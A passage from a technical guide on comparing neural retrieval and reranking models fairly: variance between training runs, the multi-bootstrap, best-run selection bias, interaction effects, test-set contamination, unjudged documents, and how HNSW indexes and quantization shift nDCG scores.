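With 300 queries and one run per method, the bootstrap interval is about a quarter narrower than it should be. If the two methods were equally good, the interval would exclude zero in about 14% of comparisons instead of 5%. With 3,000 queries, it would exclude zero in about half. A larger benchmark measures the difference between the two checkpoints more precisely, which makes it easier to mistake a lucky run for a better method.

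A researcher who knows the spread between runs from earlier work can roughly correct the bootstrap standard error by adding 2s²/S to its square and taking the square root, where s is the standard deviation of one method's benchmark score between runs. The result is slightly too large because both terms include the run-by-query variance, which is therefore counted twice.

### Resampling runs and queries together

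Sellam and colleagues proposed the *multi-bootstrap* for this situation. It needs a table of scores for each method, with one row per training run and one column per query. Each resample draws rows and columns at random with replacement.

```
input:  a[1..S][1..n], b[1..S][1..n]   # runs by queries
        resamples

for k = 1 to resamples:
    runs_a  = S run numbers drawn with replacement
    runs_b  = S run numbers drawn with replacement
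    queries = n positions drawn with replacement
    result[k] = mean of a over runs_a and queries
              - mean of b over runs_b and queries

sort result and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles
```

Each bootstrap draw uses the same resampled queries for both methods, as in the ordinary paired bootstrap, but resamples each method's training runs separately. If runs with the same number started from the same pretrained weights, such as run 3 of method A and run 3 of method B, the runs are also paired, and each draw should use the same run numbers for both methods. If one side is a single released model, only the other side's runs can vary, so the claim compares a method with a checkpoint.

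With one run per method, every draw picks that run, so the multi-bootstrap becomes the ordinary bootstrap over queries and leaves out variation between runs. With a few runs, it includes this variation but underestimates it, for the same reason that the ordinary bootstrap is too narrow with few queries. With S runs per method, the estimated run term of the variance is on average (S−1)/S of the correct value, which is half with two runs and 80% with five.

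For a handful of runs, a t interval on the run averages is a useful check. On DL-19, variation between training runs gives the difference between two five-run means a standard error of 0.44 points. The t multiplier for ten runs in two groups is 2.31, so two methods would have to differ by about 1.0 point before chance variation in training became an unlikely explanation. This interval treats the 43 queries as fixed.

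### How many runs to train

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a study outside ranking, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences in results between training datasets. They then trained one setup three times, changing only the seed, and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than this 7.7-point range.

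They give the standard formula for the number of runs per method needed for a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level, where σ is the standard deviation between runs:

$$S\gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With their standard deviation of 4.4 points, they would need about 11 runs per method to detect a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 to detect 3.2 points, more than they could run in either case. For the sparse encoder, detecting a one-point difference on DL-19 would take about ten runs per method, and detecting a 0.1-point difference on the BEIR average would take about four. The formula ignores the uncertainty from the queries and somewhat underestimates the number of runs needed when S is small.

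It also assumes that results across runs are roughly normally distributed, but two of the three Greek runs agreed closely and the third collapsed. Seed 13 of the MultiContrievers was a more extreme case. If one run in 25 fails, a set of five runs will include no failure about 80% of the time, and its standard deviation will then be misleadingly small. For a method that sometimes fails, the failure rate is as important as the mean, and leaving failed runs out of the average hides it.

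Another option is to repeat the comparison on different base models. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight base models once on each of four datasets, which differed in where the answer appeared in a document. On one test, all eight models scored higher when trained on the dataset with evenly spread answers than on the one with answers at the beginning, by an average of 7.4 points. If the two datasets were equally good, all eight models would favor the same one less than 1% of the time. Only five of the eight scored higher with evenly spread answers than with answers in the middle, and the average gain was 1.2 points, which chance could explain. Each difference includes its own training noise, so the eight together support a claim about the data even though no model was trained twice on the same dataset.

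### Why seed 42 doesn't pair two methods

Comparing models on the same queries works because a hard query is hard for both. Many papers also use the same training seed for every method, often 42, but this would pair the comparison only if a seed that is lucky for method A were also lucky for method B.

There is usually no reason to expect the same seed to affect two methods in the same way, because each program uses the seed's random numbers differently. If method B has one more layer than method A, the numbers that set A's last weights go to a different part of B, and every later random choice changes too. A different batch size or training set also changes which examples appear together. Geng and Yang used seed 42 for all their main experiments, but BERT and ModernBERT have different sizes and vocabularies, so their starting values don't correspond.

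If the two methods' scores in matched runs have a correlation of r, the run term falls from $2\sigma_T^2/S$ to $2\sigma_T^2(1-r)/S$. To make r large, the methods have to share something that affects quality in both, such as the same pretrained weights. For example, a researcher can apply both methods to each of the 25 released versions of BERT and analyse the 25 differences in score. Saving the data order to a file and using it for both methods may help a little more. With several matched runs, one can calculate r from the scores instead of assuming it.

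Training both methods with the same seed stops the researcher from picking a favourable seed for each, but a single run of each method with seed 42 doesn't show how much the results vary between seeds.

### Choosing the best run

Reporting only the highest score from several training runs overstates how good a method is. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

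| Runs tried | Expected excess of the best run, in SDs | On DL-19 (SD 0.69) | On verse finding (SD 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.1 points | 4.5 points |
| 25 | 1.97 | 1.4 points | 5.7 points |

Reporting only the best training run biases the comparison most when only the new method gets several runs. Giving both methods the same number of runs helps, but still favours the method whose scores vary more between runs. A bootstrap over queries can't detect this bias, because it resamples scores from the best run only.

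A reported run can also be the best one by chance. Seed 42, which Geng and Yang originally reported, turned out to have the highest BEIR average of their five seeds. One seed has to come first, and the excess was only 0.06 points, but a reader of the single-run result couldn't have known that.

Choosing between checkpoints of one run has the same effect. *ItColBERT* deals with this by splitting each benchmark's queries by identifier into a selection half and a report half. The training program has access only to the selection half, and decisions about whether a new training idea worked are based on the report half. For the released model, which was the best of five checkpoints, nDCG@10 was 0.389 on the report half and 0.401 on all 200 queries, which implies about 0.414 on the selection half. Selection would produce a gap in this direction, but two sets of about 100 queries could easily differ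 by that much without it.

The split widens the interval, by about 40% if it halves the number of queries. A separate development set avoids this. *CoHyDE* uses a tenth of its training queries as a development set to choose the number of training rounds.

Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh queries gives an unbiased estimate of that checkpoint's performance, but not of what a typical run would achieve. If the method is "train five times and keep the best on the development set", a researcher has to repeat that whole procedure, and the baseline should get five attempts too.

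### Rankers that sample their output

A language model that samples its output may rank the same documents differently each time, even with fixed weights, whereas an encoder's rankings normally vary only between index builds.

Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* splits the uncertainty of such a comparison into two parts. *Data noise* comes from the choice of questions, and *prediction noise* comes from the different answers a model might give to the same question. Their variances add up to the total. If D is the difference between the two models' scores on a random question, and each model gives K independent answers per question, the variance of the mean difference over n questions is

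$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[D\mid \text{question}]\big)+\frac{\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(D\mid \text{question})\big]}{K}\right).$$

Wang found that prediction noise was usually the larger part once the comparison was paired, since pairing reduces only the data noise.

The table shows how much repeated answers can help on 164 questions, the size of the coding benchmark HumanEval. The figures are calculated rather than measured, using the earlier example of right-or-wrong answers, which is based on Miller's formulas.

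| Answers per question | Data noise (variance) | Prediction noise (variance) | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.032 |
| 16 | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| Unlimited | 0.083 | 0 | 0.023 |

Four answers per question cut the standard error by more than a third. Going from 16 to unlimited answers gains little, because only more questions can reduce the data noise.

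Wang's measurements come from question answering and coding, where an answer is typically right or wrong. Swapping two neighbouring documents changes nDCG@10 only slightly, so a reranker's prediction noise may well be smaller. Running the reranker several times on the same candidate lists and comparing its scores query by query would test this. These repeated runs take far less compute than retraining, but they don't measure how much scores vary between training runs.

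## Holding the encoder, corpus and candidate list fixed

When two systems use different encoders, they also produce different candidate lists. If their rerankers differ too, the gap between their scores combines the effects of all three changes. More queries or training runs would narrow the interval on that gap, but they wouldn't show how much each change contributed.

### Why one gap can't be divided

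Suppose a team replaces both its encoder and its reranker, and nDCG@10 rises from 0.50 to 0.64. The team then tests the other two combinations.

| | Old reranker | New reranker | Gain from the new reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old encoder | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| New encoder | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Gain from the new encoder | 0.12 | 0.04 | |

The new reranker adds 0.10 with the old encoder but only 0.02 with the new one. The *interaction* is the second gain minus the first, or −0.08. Replacing both components adds 0.14, which is the encoder's 0.12 plus the reranker's 0.10, minus 0.08 because the two improvements partly correct the same errors.

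The scores 0.50 and 0.64 alone don't show how much of the gain came from the encoder and how much from the reranker. The encoder could have contributed all of it. Upgrading one component at a time doesn't resolve this either, because the reranker appears to add 0.10 if the team installs it first and 0.02 if the team installs it second.

With per-query scores for all four combinations, the paired bootstrap can put an interval on the interaction. If $s_{er}(q)$ is the score on query $q$ with encoder $e$ and reranker $r$ (1 for old, 2 for new), the quantity to resample is

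$$I(q)=\big[s_{22}(q)-s_{21}(q)\big]-\big[s_{12}(q)-s_{11}(q)\big].$$

An interaction is usually harder to measure than a single gain. If the reranker's per-query gains have the same variance with both encoders and are uncorrelated, $I(q)$ has twice that variance, so the same precision takes twice as many queries. The interaction also needs its own test, because a gain can be significant with one encoder and not with the other even when the two gains are almost equal. One interval may lie just above zero while the other just includes it.

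### A reranker on weak and strong candidate lists

*When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* found a large interaction of this kind. The reranker it examines averages two scores that a language model produces for each candidate passage. The first is the probability that the passage is relevant, and the second comes from comparing the passage with an "anchor", a reference text built from the top search results. The original evaluation used only BM25 candidates, so the new study kept the reranker and replaced BM25 with an encoder called E5.

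On DL-20, a web-search test with 54 queries, the reranker raised nDCG@10 by 0.197 over BM25 alone but by only 0.013 over E5 alone. E5 alone scored about 0.23 higher than BM25 alone. Using E5 and the reranker together improved on BM25 by about 0.24, less than the 0.43 sum of their separate gains. On SciFact, adding the reranker lowered E5's score by 0.010.

The choice of queries is unlikely to explain an interaction of −0.184. Even if $I(q)$ had a standard deviation of 0.35, the standard error of its mean over 54 queries would be 0.048, and the interaction would be nearly four standard errors from zero. The interaction is probably negative because E5 already ranks many relevant passages near the top, so the reranker has fewer mistakes to correct.

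The first stage may also affect which parts of the reranker are worth keeping. With BM25, averaging the two scores was significantly better than using the anchor score alone in 4 of 12 settings, after correcting for multiple tests. With E5, averaging was significantly better on none of eight BEIR datasets and significantly worse on one, DBpedia-Entity, by 0.014. With a second encoder, BGE, the score on that dataset fell by 0.019. The 12 BM25 settings all come from web search, so the BM25 and E5 results also differ in their test queries. This makes them weaker evidence of an interaction than the DL-20 result. Still, someone who uses a strong encoder has little reason to rely on the BM25 finding.

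### What to hold fixed

The right controls depend on the question.

| Question | Same for both sides | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Which reranker is better? | Candidate documents, their number and starting order, the text of each document | The reranker and its prompt |
| Does a training step help? | Starting weights, the other training data, the amount of training, everything at test time | The training step |
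| Which encoder is better? | Corpus version, splitting of documents, text fields, search method | The encoder and its standard input format |
| Which whole system is better? | Queries, corpus, judgments, scoring code | Everything else |

The corpus version matters because every added document is another chance to rank something irrelevant too high. Sun, Wei and Hsieh (2026), in *Corpus2Skill*, enlarged a collection on COVID-19 from about 5,000 to 50,000 documents and kept the same 200 queries. They measured token F1, the overlap in words between a generated answer and a reference answer. BM25's score fell from 0.204 to 0.169, while their own method's fell only from 0.208 to 0.191, moving it from third place to first. Its lead over the next method was 0.004, well within chance. Scores from the small and large collections therefore can't go in the same comparison, even if both collections have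 the same name.

How documents are split can also affect the comparison. Suppose one encoder accepts at most 512 tokens and another accepts 8,192. If both index whole documents, the first leaves out everything past its limit, so the comparison reflects the length limit as well as vector quality. Cutting the corpus into passages that fit both encoders removes the effect of the limit. But a buyer with long documents may want to include that effect, since encoding a whole document at once could be an advantage.

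The text given to each method can even decide which one wins. In the original evaluation of the anchor-based reranker, an elaborate anchor built by grouping similar sentences averaged 0.447 over eight datasets, while a simple one taken from the top BM25 passage averaged 0.435. In the later study, the elaborate anchor scored 0.445. The simple one scored 0.431 when it contained only the passage's title, but it beat the elaborate anchor with 0.451 when it contained the full text. The original baseline had probably used titles alone.

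Prompts and input formats are an exception to keeping conditions identical, because each model should get the format it works with. When the researchers first rebuilt the anchor-based method from its published description, its simple relevance score reached an nDCG@10 of only 0.24 on a web-search test where the original had reported 0.66. They had used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", but the model put nearly all its probability on the lowercase words. Correcting the capitalization raised the score to 0.55. Using the same prompt and scoring rule for two models could break one of them in this way without causing an error.

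### Rerankers on identical candidates

Tatar and Şener compared two commercial services, Jev and OpenAI Decisions, which return the probability that a document is relevant. Both received the same documents for each of SciFact's 300 queries. In a controlled test, each query had 100 documents, made up of every known relevant document and random fillers. In a full-corpus test, the candidates were the encoder's top 50 or top 100, with nothing added.

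| Candidates | Encoder alone | OpenAI Decisions | Jev | Jev's gain over the encoder (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pool of 100 | 0.899 | 0.946 | 0.979 | 0.080 (0.056 to 0.106) |
| Encoder's top 50 | 0.641 | 0.754 | 0.780 | 0.139 (0.108 to 0.171) |
| Encoder's top 100 | 0.641 | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.144 (0.111 to 0.177) |

The controlled pools give much higher scores because no relevant document is missing and most random fillers are easy to reject. They also leave little room for improvement, since the encoder alone scores only about 0.10 below perfect. Jev closes four fifths of that gap. The encoder's top 50 contains, on average, only 87% of a query's known relevant documents, so even a perfect reranker would score just over 0.87. Jev's gain is still larger on the top 50 because the encoder's own ordering is much worse there.

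The difference between the two services is more stable. Jev leads by 0.033 in the controlled pools (interval 0.014 to 0.054) and by 0.026 on the encoder's top 50 (0.009 to 0.043). So the controlled test shows reasonably well which service ranks better on SciFact, but it is a poor guide to how much either would improve a real search system.

Doubling the number of candidates from 50 to 100 brought in one more relevant document for each of eight queries. Jev's nDCG@10 rose by 0.005 (interval −0.005 to 0.017), and OpenAI's fell by 0.001 (interval −0.012 to 0.011). For Jev, six queries improved and 16 got worse, because new but irrelevant candidates sometimes pushed out better ones. The scoring cost per query roughly doubled.

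Other rerankers are more sensitive to the number of candidates. *OBLIQ-IR* tested a language model that reads all the candidates in one prompt and ranks them. On mathematics queries, its nDCG@10 was 0.170 with 20 candidates and 0.131 with 100. If one reranker were tested with 20 candidates and another with 100, the difference in their scores would reflect both their quality and the number of candidates, and the latter effect can be as large as 0.04.

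### Separating a training step from a reranker

The intervals that *OBLIQ-IR* reports for distillation and for its reranker don't fully separate their effects. In distillation, the encoder learns from a model that recognises an author's style, and the paper calls the effect of this step the recipe contribution. But the version without distillation also has no reranker, so on three of the four query types the comparison changes both distillation and reranking. The encoder's scores without the reranker can be used to separate the two effects.

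| Queries | Neither | Distillation only | Distillation and reranker | Change from distillation | Further change from the reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.148 | 0.140 | 0.171 | −0.008 | +0.031 |
| Twitter | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.177 | −0.007 | +0.027 |
| Congress hearings | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.281 | −0.009 | +0.094 |
| Writing style | 0.096 | 0.211 | not used | +0.116 | not used |

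On the Congress queries, the recipe's reported contribution is 0.085, with an interval from 0.049 to 0.121. The reranker raised the score by 0.094, and distillation lowered it by 0.009. The reported gains of 0.024 on mathematics and 0.020 on Twitter also come from the reranker, and distillation by itself slightly lowered both scores. These small losses may be noise, since each version of the encoder was trained only once. The writing queries are the only ones where the recipe's interval (0.103 to 0.129) describes distillation alone, because the system uses no reranker there.

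The table omits the fourth combination, a reranker on the encoder trained without distillation. That combination could matter on the Congress queries, where the top 100 contained the right passage for 33.9% of queries without distillation and 31.1% with it. The reranker would have had the right passage among its candidates slightly more often, so the full system might have done better there without distillation.

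Removing a training step usually removes some data too. Distillation added 5,000 training pairs to the mixture, so its gain on writing queries could have come from extra text of the right kind. To test this, *OBLIQ-IR* kept the number of pairs the same but replaced the documents chosen by the style model with random ones. The score on writing queries fell from 0.223 to 0.001, and 366 of the 512 queries returned the same top document. This shows that not just any additional pairs would have helped, but because the random pairs ruined the encoder, the control is a poor measure of how much distillation helps. The drop from 0.211 to 0.096 without distillation is a better measure.

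The control runs used one computing node instead of ten, so the researchers also retrained the unchanged recipe on one node. Its scores came within about 0.01 of the original on every query type. Without that rerun, the controls could only have been compared with a model that also differed in hardware.

### Crossing methods with encoder sizes

In Sun and colleagues' method, a language model finds documents by browsing a directory of summaries. To build the directory, the system groups the documents using an encoder. In the main comparison, their method used an encoder with 8 billion parameters, while the rival methods used one with 0.6 billion. The method's lead over RAPTOR, the strongest rival, could therefore have come from the larger encoder.

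To check, Sun and colleagues ran the methods with both encoders on 200 customer-support questions. RAPTOR also builds a tree of summaries but searches it by comparing vectors.

| Method | Token F1, 0.6B encoder | Token F1, 8B encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Search by vectors alone | 0.364 | 0.378 |
| RAPTOR | 0.398 | 0.421 |
| Browsing the directory | 0.461 | 0.458 |

Browsing did just as well with the small encoder as with the large one, so the larger encoder wasn't the reason for its lead over RAPTOR. RAPTOR did improve with the large encoder, which cut the lead in the paired analysis from 0.064 to 0.035. Both leads are highly significant.

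The results for *context recall*, a language model's rating of how fully the retrieved text covers the reference answer, are less stable. Browsing scored 0.084 higher with the small encoder (p = 0.007) and 0.036 lower with the large one (p = 0.22). The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.03 for each difference. The change of 0.12 between encoders would then be about 2.8 standard errors if the two differences were uncorrelated across queries, and more if they were positively correlated. The claim that browsing finds more of the needed evidence therefore holds only for the small encoder. These measures rate answers and evidence rather than the order of a ranked list, but the same crossed design works for nDCG.

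Removing one component at a time can't replace a crossed design when components depend on each other. Removing the index of named entities lowered token F1 by 0.144, listing each document in only one branch of the directory lowered it by 0.123, and removing example documents from the summaries lowered it by 0.055. If these losses added up, making all three changes would lower the score from 0.456 to 0.134, below the 0.345 that plain BM25 achieved. Each loss measures how much the complete system relies on one component, but it can't be read as a share of the system's lead over another system.

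### Training on the evaluation corpus

Two models can search the same corpus with the same candidates even though only one has already learned from that corpus. *Association ≠ Similarity* (Dury, 2026) shows how much this can affect the score. The task is to find two passages that together answer a question, such as one naming a film's director and another giving the director's birthplace. Dury trained a small network on pairs of passages that belong to the same question, then used it to reorder an encoder's top 100 results. The score is Recall@5, the percentage of needed passages that appear in the first five results.

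| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Change in Recall@5 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Include those of the test questions | 20,742 | +8.57 points (8.11 to 9.03) |
| Training questions only | 8,758 | +0.10 points (−0.25 to 0.47) |

Both results use the same encoder, corpus and 7,405 test questions. The first interval is narrow and far from zero, but the network had been trained on the same pairs of passages it had to find in the test. The second network was trained without those pairs, and its gain was close to zero. It also had fewer training pairs, but another version trained on 14,622 pairs from the test questions gained 8.43 points, so most of the benefit evidently came from training on the test answers.

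Dury argues that learning from the target corpus mirrors normal practice, since companies build a search index for a particular collection. That is a fair defence of learning from the documents but not from the labelled answers, because a deployed search system receives new questions for which nobody has yet labelled the right passages. A fairer test would train the network on some questions about a corpus and score it on other questions about the same corpus.

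*OBLIQ-IR* has a milder version of this problem. A language model wrote the encoder's training queries from documents in the benchmark's own collections, though without using the relevance judgments. The paper therefore does not claim that the encoder would do well on unfamiliar tasks of this kind. The encoder's lead over general-purpose encoders is evidence for adapting an encoder to a known collection, but it does not show that the encoder is better in general.

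### Documents that nobody judged

Fixed relevance judgments can also put a new model at a disadvantage. Standard scoring counts unjudged documents as irrelevant, so the model gets no credit for relevant documents that earlier systems missed.

Fröbe and colleagues examined this on TREC-COVID, where assessors later judged the previously unjudged documents for three learned models. The table compares these models with the best run from the benchmark's first round, whose top ten results were all judged from the start.

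| System | Unjudged in the top ten | nDCG@10, unjudged counted as irrelevant | Unjudged removed | Grades estimated by sampling | After full judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 22% | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| ColBERT | 17% | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| TAS-B | 41% | 0.481 | 0.705 | 0.633 | 0.555 |
| Best first-round run | 0% | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 |

With the original judgments, ANCE was 0.027 behind the first-round run. After full judging it was 0.056 ahead.

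Removing unjudged documents from the ranking overcorrects, putting TAS-B ahead of the first-round run even though TAS-B's true score is far lower. Fröbe and colleagues instead draw grades for the unjudged documents at random many times, with probabilities based on the judged documents in the same ranking and on all the judged documents for that query. The most likely resulting score was the closest of the three estimates for ANCE and ColBERT. For TAS-B it was 0.078 too high, while counting unjudged documents as irrelevant gave a score 0.074 too low. Judging the missing documents is better where a team has the resources. Otherwise, a comparison should at least report the share of unjudged documents in each model's top ten, because a gap of 0.03 means little if that share is 2% for one model and 30% for the other.

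Even with a shared candidate list, missing judgments can affect the comparison, since one reranker may move more unjudged documents into the top ten than the other. Changing the judgments can also remove a lead. On the Twitter queries, *OBLIQ-IR* scored 0.177 against 0.141 for a search agent built on GPT-5.2. Under a second, pooled set of judgments, the scores were 0.212 and 0.215.

### Same settings, or each at its best

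Holding a setting fixed is fair only if the setting suits both models. Dury's network has a weight that sets how much its own score counts relative to the encoder's. These are the changes in Recall@5, in points, for each weight.

| Weight | Trained with the test questions' pairs | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +6.4 | +0.1 |
| 0.40 | +7.7 | −0.8 |
| 0.50 | +8.6 | −2.8 |
| 0.60 | +8.8 | −6.0 |
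| 0.70 | +8.4 | −11.3 |

The second network makes the results noticeably worse at a shared weight of 0.50 but is harmless at its own best tested weight, and a weight below 0.30 might have worked slightly better. The conclusion about learning from the test questions holds at either weight. The choice of weight does change the conclusion about BM25, which Dury also used to reorder the same candidates. BM25 improved Recall@5 by 0.76 points at a weight of 0.10 but made the results worse at 0.20 and above, so a test at 0.50 alone would have missed the improvement.

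*OBLIQ-IR* gives a similar example for the number of candidates. It compares a single-prompt reranker with a tournament, in which a language model repeatedly picks the best few documents from small groups. On mathematics queries with 100 candidates, the tournament scored 0.171 and the single-prompt reranker 0.131. With the best setting tested for each, they scored 0.176 and 0.170. The tournament is therefore much better at handling a long list, but hardly better when each reranker uses the number of candidates that suits it. The tournament also needs at least 13 language model calls per query, while the single-prompt reranker needs one.

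A "same settings" comparison supports the claim that replacing B with A in an existing system, and changing nothing else, would improve it. An "each at its best" comparison supports the claim that a team free to adjust the system would do better with A, but only if both models get an *equal tuning budget*, meaning the same number of trial settings, the same development queries and similar computing time. Otherwise the model with more trials has more chances of a lucky score, as does a method whose developers train it several times and report the best run.

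The settings, like the checkpoint, should be chosen using development queries, not the test queries. Dury picked the weight of 0.60 on the same questions used for the final score. This raised the score by only 0.21 points over a weight of 0.50, but the harm could be greater on a benchmark with 50 queries. A new method tuned for months by its inventors will often beat a baseline left at its default settings, and that comparison supports neither claim.

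## How the index and numerical precision change scores

The software that runs a model and produces its ranked list can change the score even when the encoder, corpus and candidate list are fixed. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change only how a single model is served.

### Exact search and HNSW

Exact search, such as with a flat index, compares the query with every document vector, so it always returns the documents that the encoder ranks highest. With five million documents, that takes five million comparisons per query.

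Approximate search makes far fewer comparisons than exact search but sometimes misses a document. The most common approximate index is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a graph in which each vector has links to some of its near neighbours. The graph has several layers, from a top layer with only a few vectors to a bottom layer with all of them. A search starts in the top layer, repeatedly moves to a linked vector closer to the query, and drops down a layer when no link leads closer. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best vectors found so far and explores their neighbours until the list stops improving. It misses a relevant document if none of the links it explores lead to that document.

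Three settings control how thorough an HNSW search is. M is the number of links per vector, efConstruction is the number of candidate neighbours when adding a vector, and efSearch is the number of candidates kept during a search. Ma, Teofili and Lin (2023), in *Anserini Gets Dense Retrieval*, varied efSearch for one encoder on 6,980 web queries and 8.8 million passages. They measured MRR@10, which gives each query a score of 1 if the first relevant passage is at rank 1, 1/2 if it is at rank 2, and so on. Exact search scored 0.390.

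| efSearch | Lucene's HNSW | Faiss's HNSW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.255 | 0.191 |
| 100 | 0.361 | 0.354 |
| 1,000 | 0.384 | 0.381 |

Switching between Lucene and Faiss, two widely used search libraries, changed the score by 0.064 at an efSearch of 10, with the same vectors and nominally the same settings.

Saying that a system "used HNSW with default settings" reveals little, because the defaults differ between systems. Elliott and Clark (2024), in *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall*, collected the defaults of 14 systems. The default efSearch was 10 in Chroma and Redis, 16 in Faiss, 128 in Qdrant and 2,000 in one version of Marqo. Some of these have probably changed since.

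### What approximate search costs

Lin compared exact search with HNSW on BEIR, using one encoder (BGE-base) and an efSearch of 1,000. Building an HNSW index is partly random, so Lin built each index five times. Lin also tested 8-bit vectors, which store each number in one byte instead of four. The table shows the average loss in nDCG@10 compared with exact search on the original vectors, so negative values are gains. For HNSW, the brackets show the range over the five builds.

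| Collection | Documents | Queries | HNSW | 8-bit, every vector compared | 8-bit with HNSW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 171,000 | 50 | 0.000 | −0.003 | −0.003 |
| Quora | 523,000 | 10,000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| TREC-NEWS | 595,000 | 57 | 0.001 (−0.004 to 0.007) | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 7,405 | 0.010 (0.009 to 0.011) | 0.000 | 0.018 |
| FEVER | 5.4 million | 6,666 | 0.005 (0.004 to 0.006) | 0.001 | 0.010 |
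| Climate-FEVER | 5.4 million | 1,535 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| BioASQ | 14.9 million | 500 | 0.015 (0.011 to 0.020) | 0.003 | 0.017 |

The loss tends to grow with the size of the collection, but size isn't the only cause. FEVER and Climate-FEVER have almost the same number of documents, yet HNSW lowered the score by 0.005 on one and not at all on the other. The losses from HNSW and 8-bit vectors also aren't additive. On HotpotQA, 8-bit vectors caused no loss with exact search, but adding them to HNSW raised the loss from 0.010 to 0.018.

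Lin warns that when two encoders are close in quality, it is hard to tell a worse model from an "unlucky" index. On BioASQ, scores from two builds of the same index could differ by 0.009.

Exact search avoids this problem and is often practical for a benchmark. On Lin's desktop computer, it answered 7.6 HotpotQA queries a second, so the whole set takes about 16 minutes, plus four minutes to build the index. HNSW answers the queries in under two minutes, but its index took 33 minutes to build, so exact search is faster overall for a single evaluation.

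Lin's study covers only one encoder and a dated version of Lucene, from December 2023, but newer measurements show losses of similar size. *As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) tests a small encoder on a laptop with 200 web queries. It also tests IVF, an index that sorts vectors into clusters and searches only the most promising ones.

| Documents | Exact | HNSW | IVF |
|---|---|---|---|
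| 500,000 | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.763 |
| 1 million | 0.736 | 0.719 | 0.677 |

HNSW already lowered the score by 0.012 at 500,000 documents, whereas Lin found almost no loss on collections of similar size. The most likely reason is that efSearch was 64, far below Lin's 1,000, though the encoder and software also differed. *VecDBLens* (2026), which tests vector databases, found that Faiss's HNSW kept on average 98.8% of exact search's top-ten recall, and CAGRA, a graph index for graphics processors, kept 99.6%.

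An index can find most of the true nearest neighbours on average and still miss many of them for some queries. In *Analyzing and Reducing Search Quality Differences in Vector Similarity Search* (2026), an index found 99% of the true nearest neighbours for one group of queries and only 21% for another, with the same search settings. If the second group is one of the query types in a results table, the index could account for most of a model's apparent weakness on that type.

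### The same index can favour one encoder

The index may lower one encoder's scores more than another's, even when both use the same index and settings. Elliott and Clark ran 16 encoders on seven datasets with an efSearch of 10. With Faiss, the average loss in nDCG@10 ranged from 0.025 to 0.070, and some encoders moved up or down the ranking by three places. For example, bge-base-en-v1.5 beat gte-base by 0.4275 to 0.4244 under exact search but lost by 0.3922 to 0.3991 under HNSW in Faiss.

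An efSearch of 10 is low for returning ten documents, and a longer candidate list would shrink these losses. Elliott and Clark also found that the share of true neighbours retrieved depends on the order in which documents are added to the index. That share shifted by up to 12.8 percentage points with a deliberately unfavourable order, and by up to 8 points when they added a shop's products one category at a time.

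Herman (2026), in *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins*, attributes the unequal losses to how each encoder spreads out its vectors. A small approximation error can swap the tenth-best and fiftieth-best documents if their scores are close, but not if the gap is wide. Common corrections also affect models differently. One index for multi-vector models condenses each document's vectors into a single vector. For GTE-ModernColBERT, it recovered only 14% of the exact top ten. Subtracting the average vector first raised this to 47%, but lowered recall for ColBERTv2 by 12 to 16 percentage points.

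A comparison meant to find the better encoder should use exact search for both, because scores under HNSW show only which encoder works better in that particular index.

### Smaller vectors and compressed weights

Storing numbers with fewer bits is called *quantization*. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) is the largest comparison of quantized vectors, covering 33 encoders on 551 small retrieval tasks.

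| Stored vectors | Average change in nDCG@10 | After rescoring the top 100 with the original vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per number | −1.95 points | −0.09 points |
| 1 bit per number | −6.50 points | −0.93 points |

Lin's 8-bit vectors lost much less than 1.95 points, and *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) found no loss for retrieval with 8-bit vectors of 1,024 numbers. The studies used different encoders and software, and "8-bit" doesn't specify how to round. Tateno divides the range between each dimension's smallest and largest value in the corpus into 256 equal steps, so one extreme value makes all the steps in that dimension coarser. Tateno also found that the damage from 1-bit storage depends on how a model was trained and can't be predicted from the model's size, so comparing two encoders on 1-bit vectors partly measures how well each tolerates compression.

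Some encoders also allow *truncation*, which keeps only the first part of each vector. This works well when training has put the most useful information in the early numbers. Only 11 of Tateno's 33 encoders supported truncation to 256 numbers, so cutting every model's vectors to that length would penalise the other 22. In *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization*, cutting vectors to eight numbers reduced the retrieval score to 0.06, and to zero with 1-bit storage, although vectors of that length still scored 70 to 71% on judging whether two texts match.

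The encoder's weights can also be compressed. In *Where Post-Training Quantization Breaks Text Embedders*, Han (2026) stored the weights of five encoders in 4 bits and left the index at full precision. With a fine-grained version of the method, the encoders kept between 98.7% and 100.4% of their average nDCG@10. But in the four encoders for which Han measured changes in the top ten, 13 to 22% of the documents changed. Nearly all of those that dropped out were not relevant, so the score hardly moved. The change could still matter for a reranker, which would receive a different candidate list.

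### Prefixes and input length

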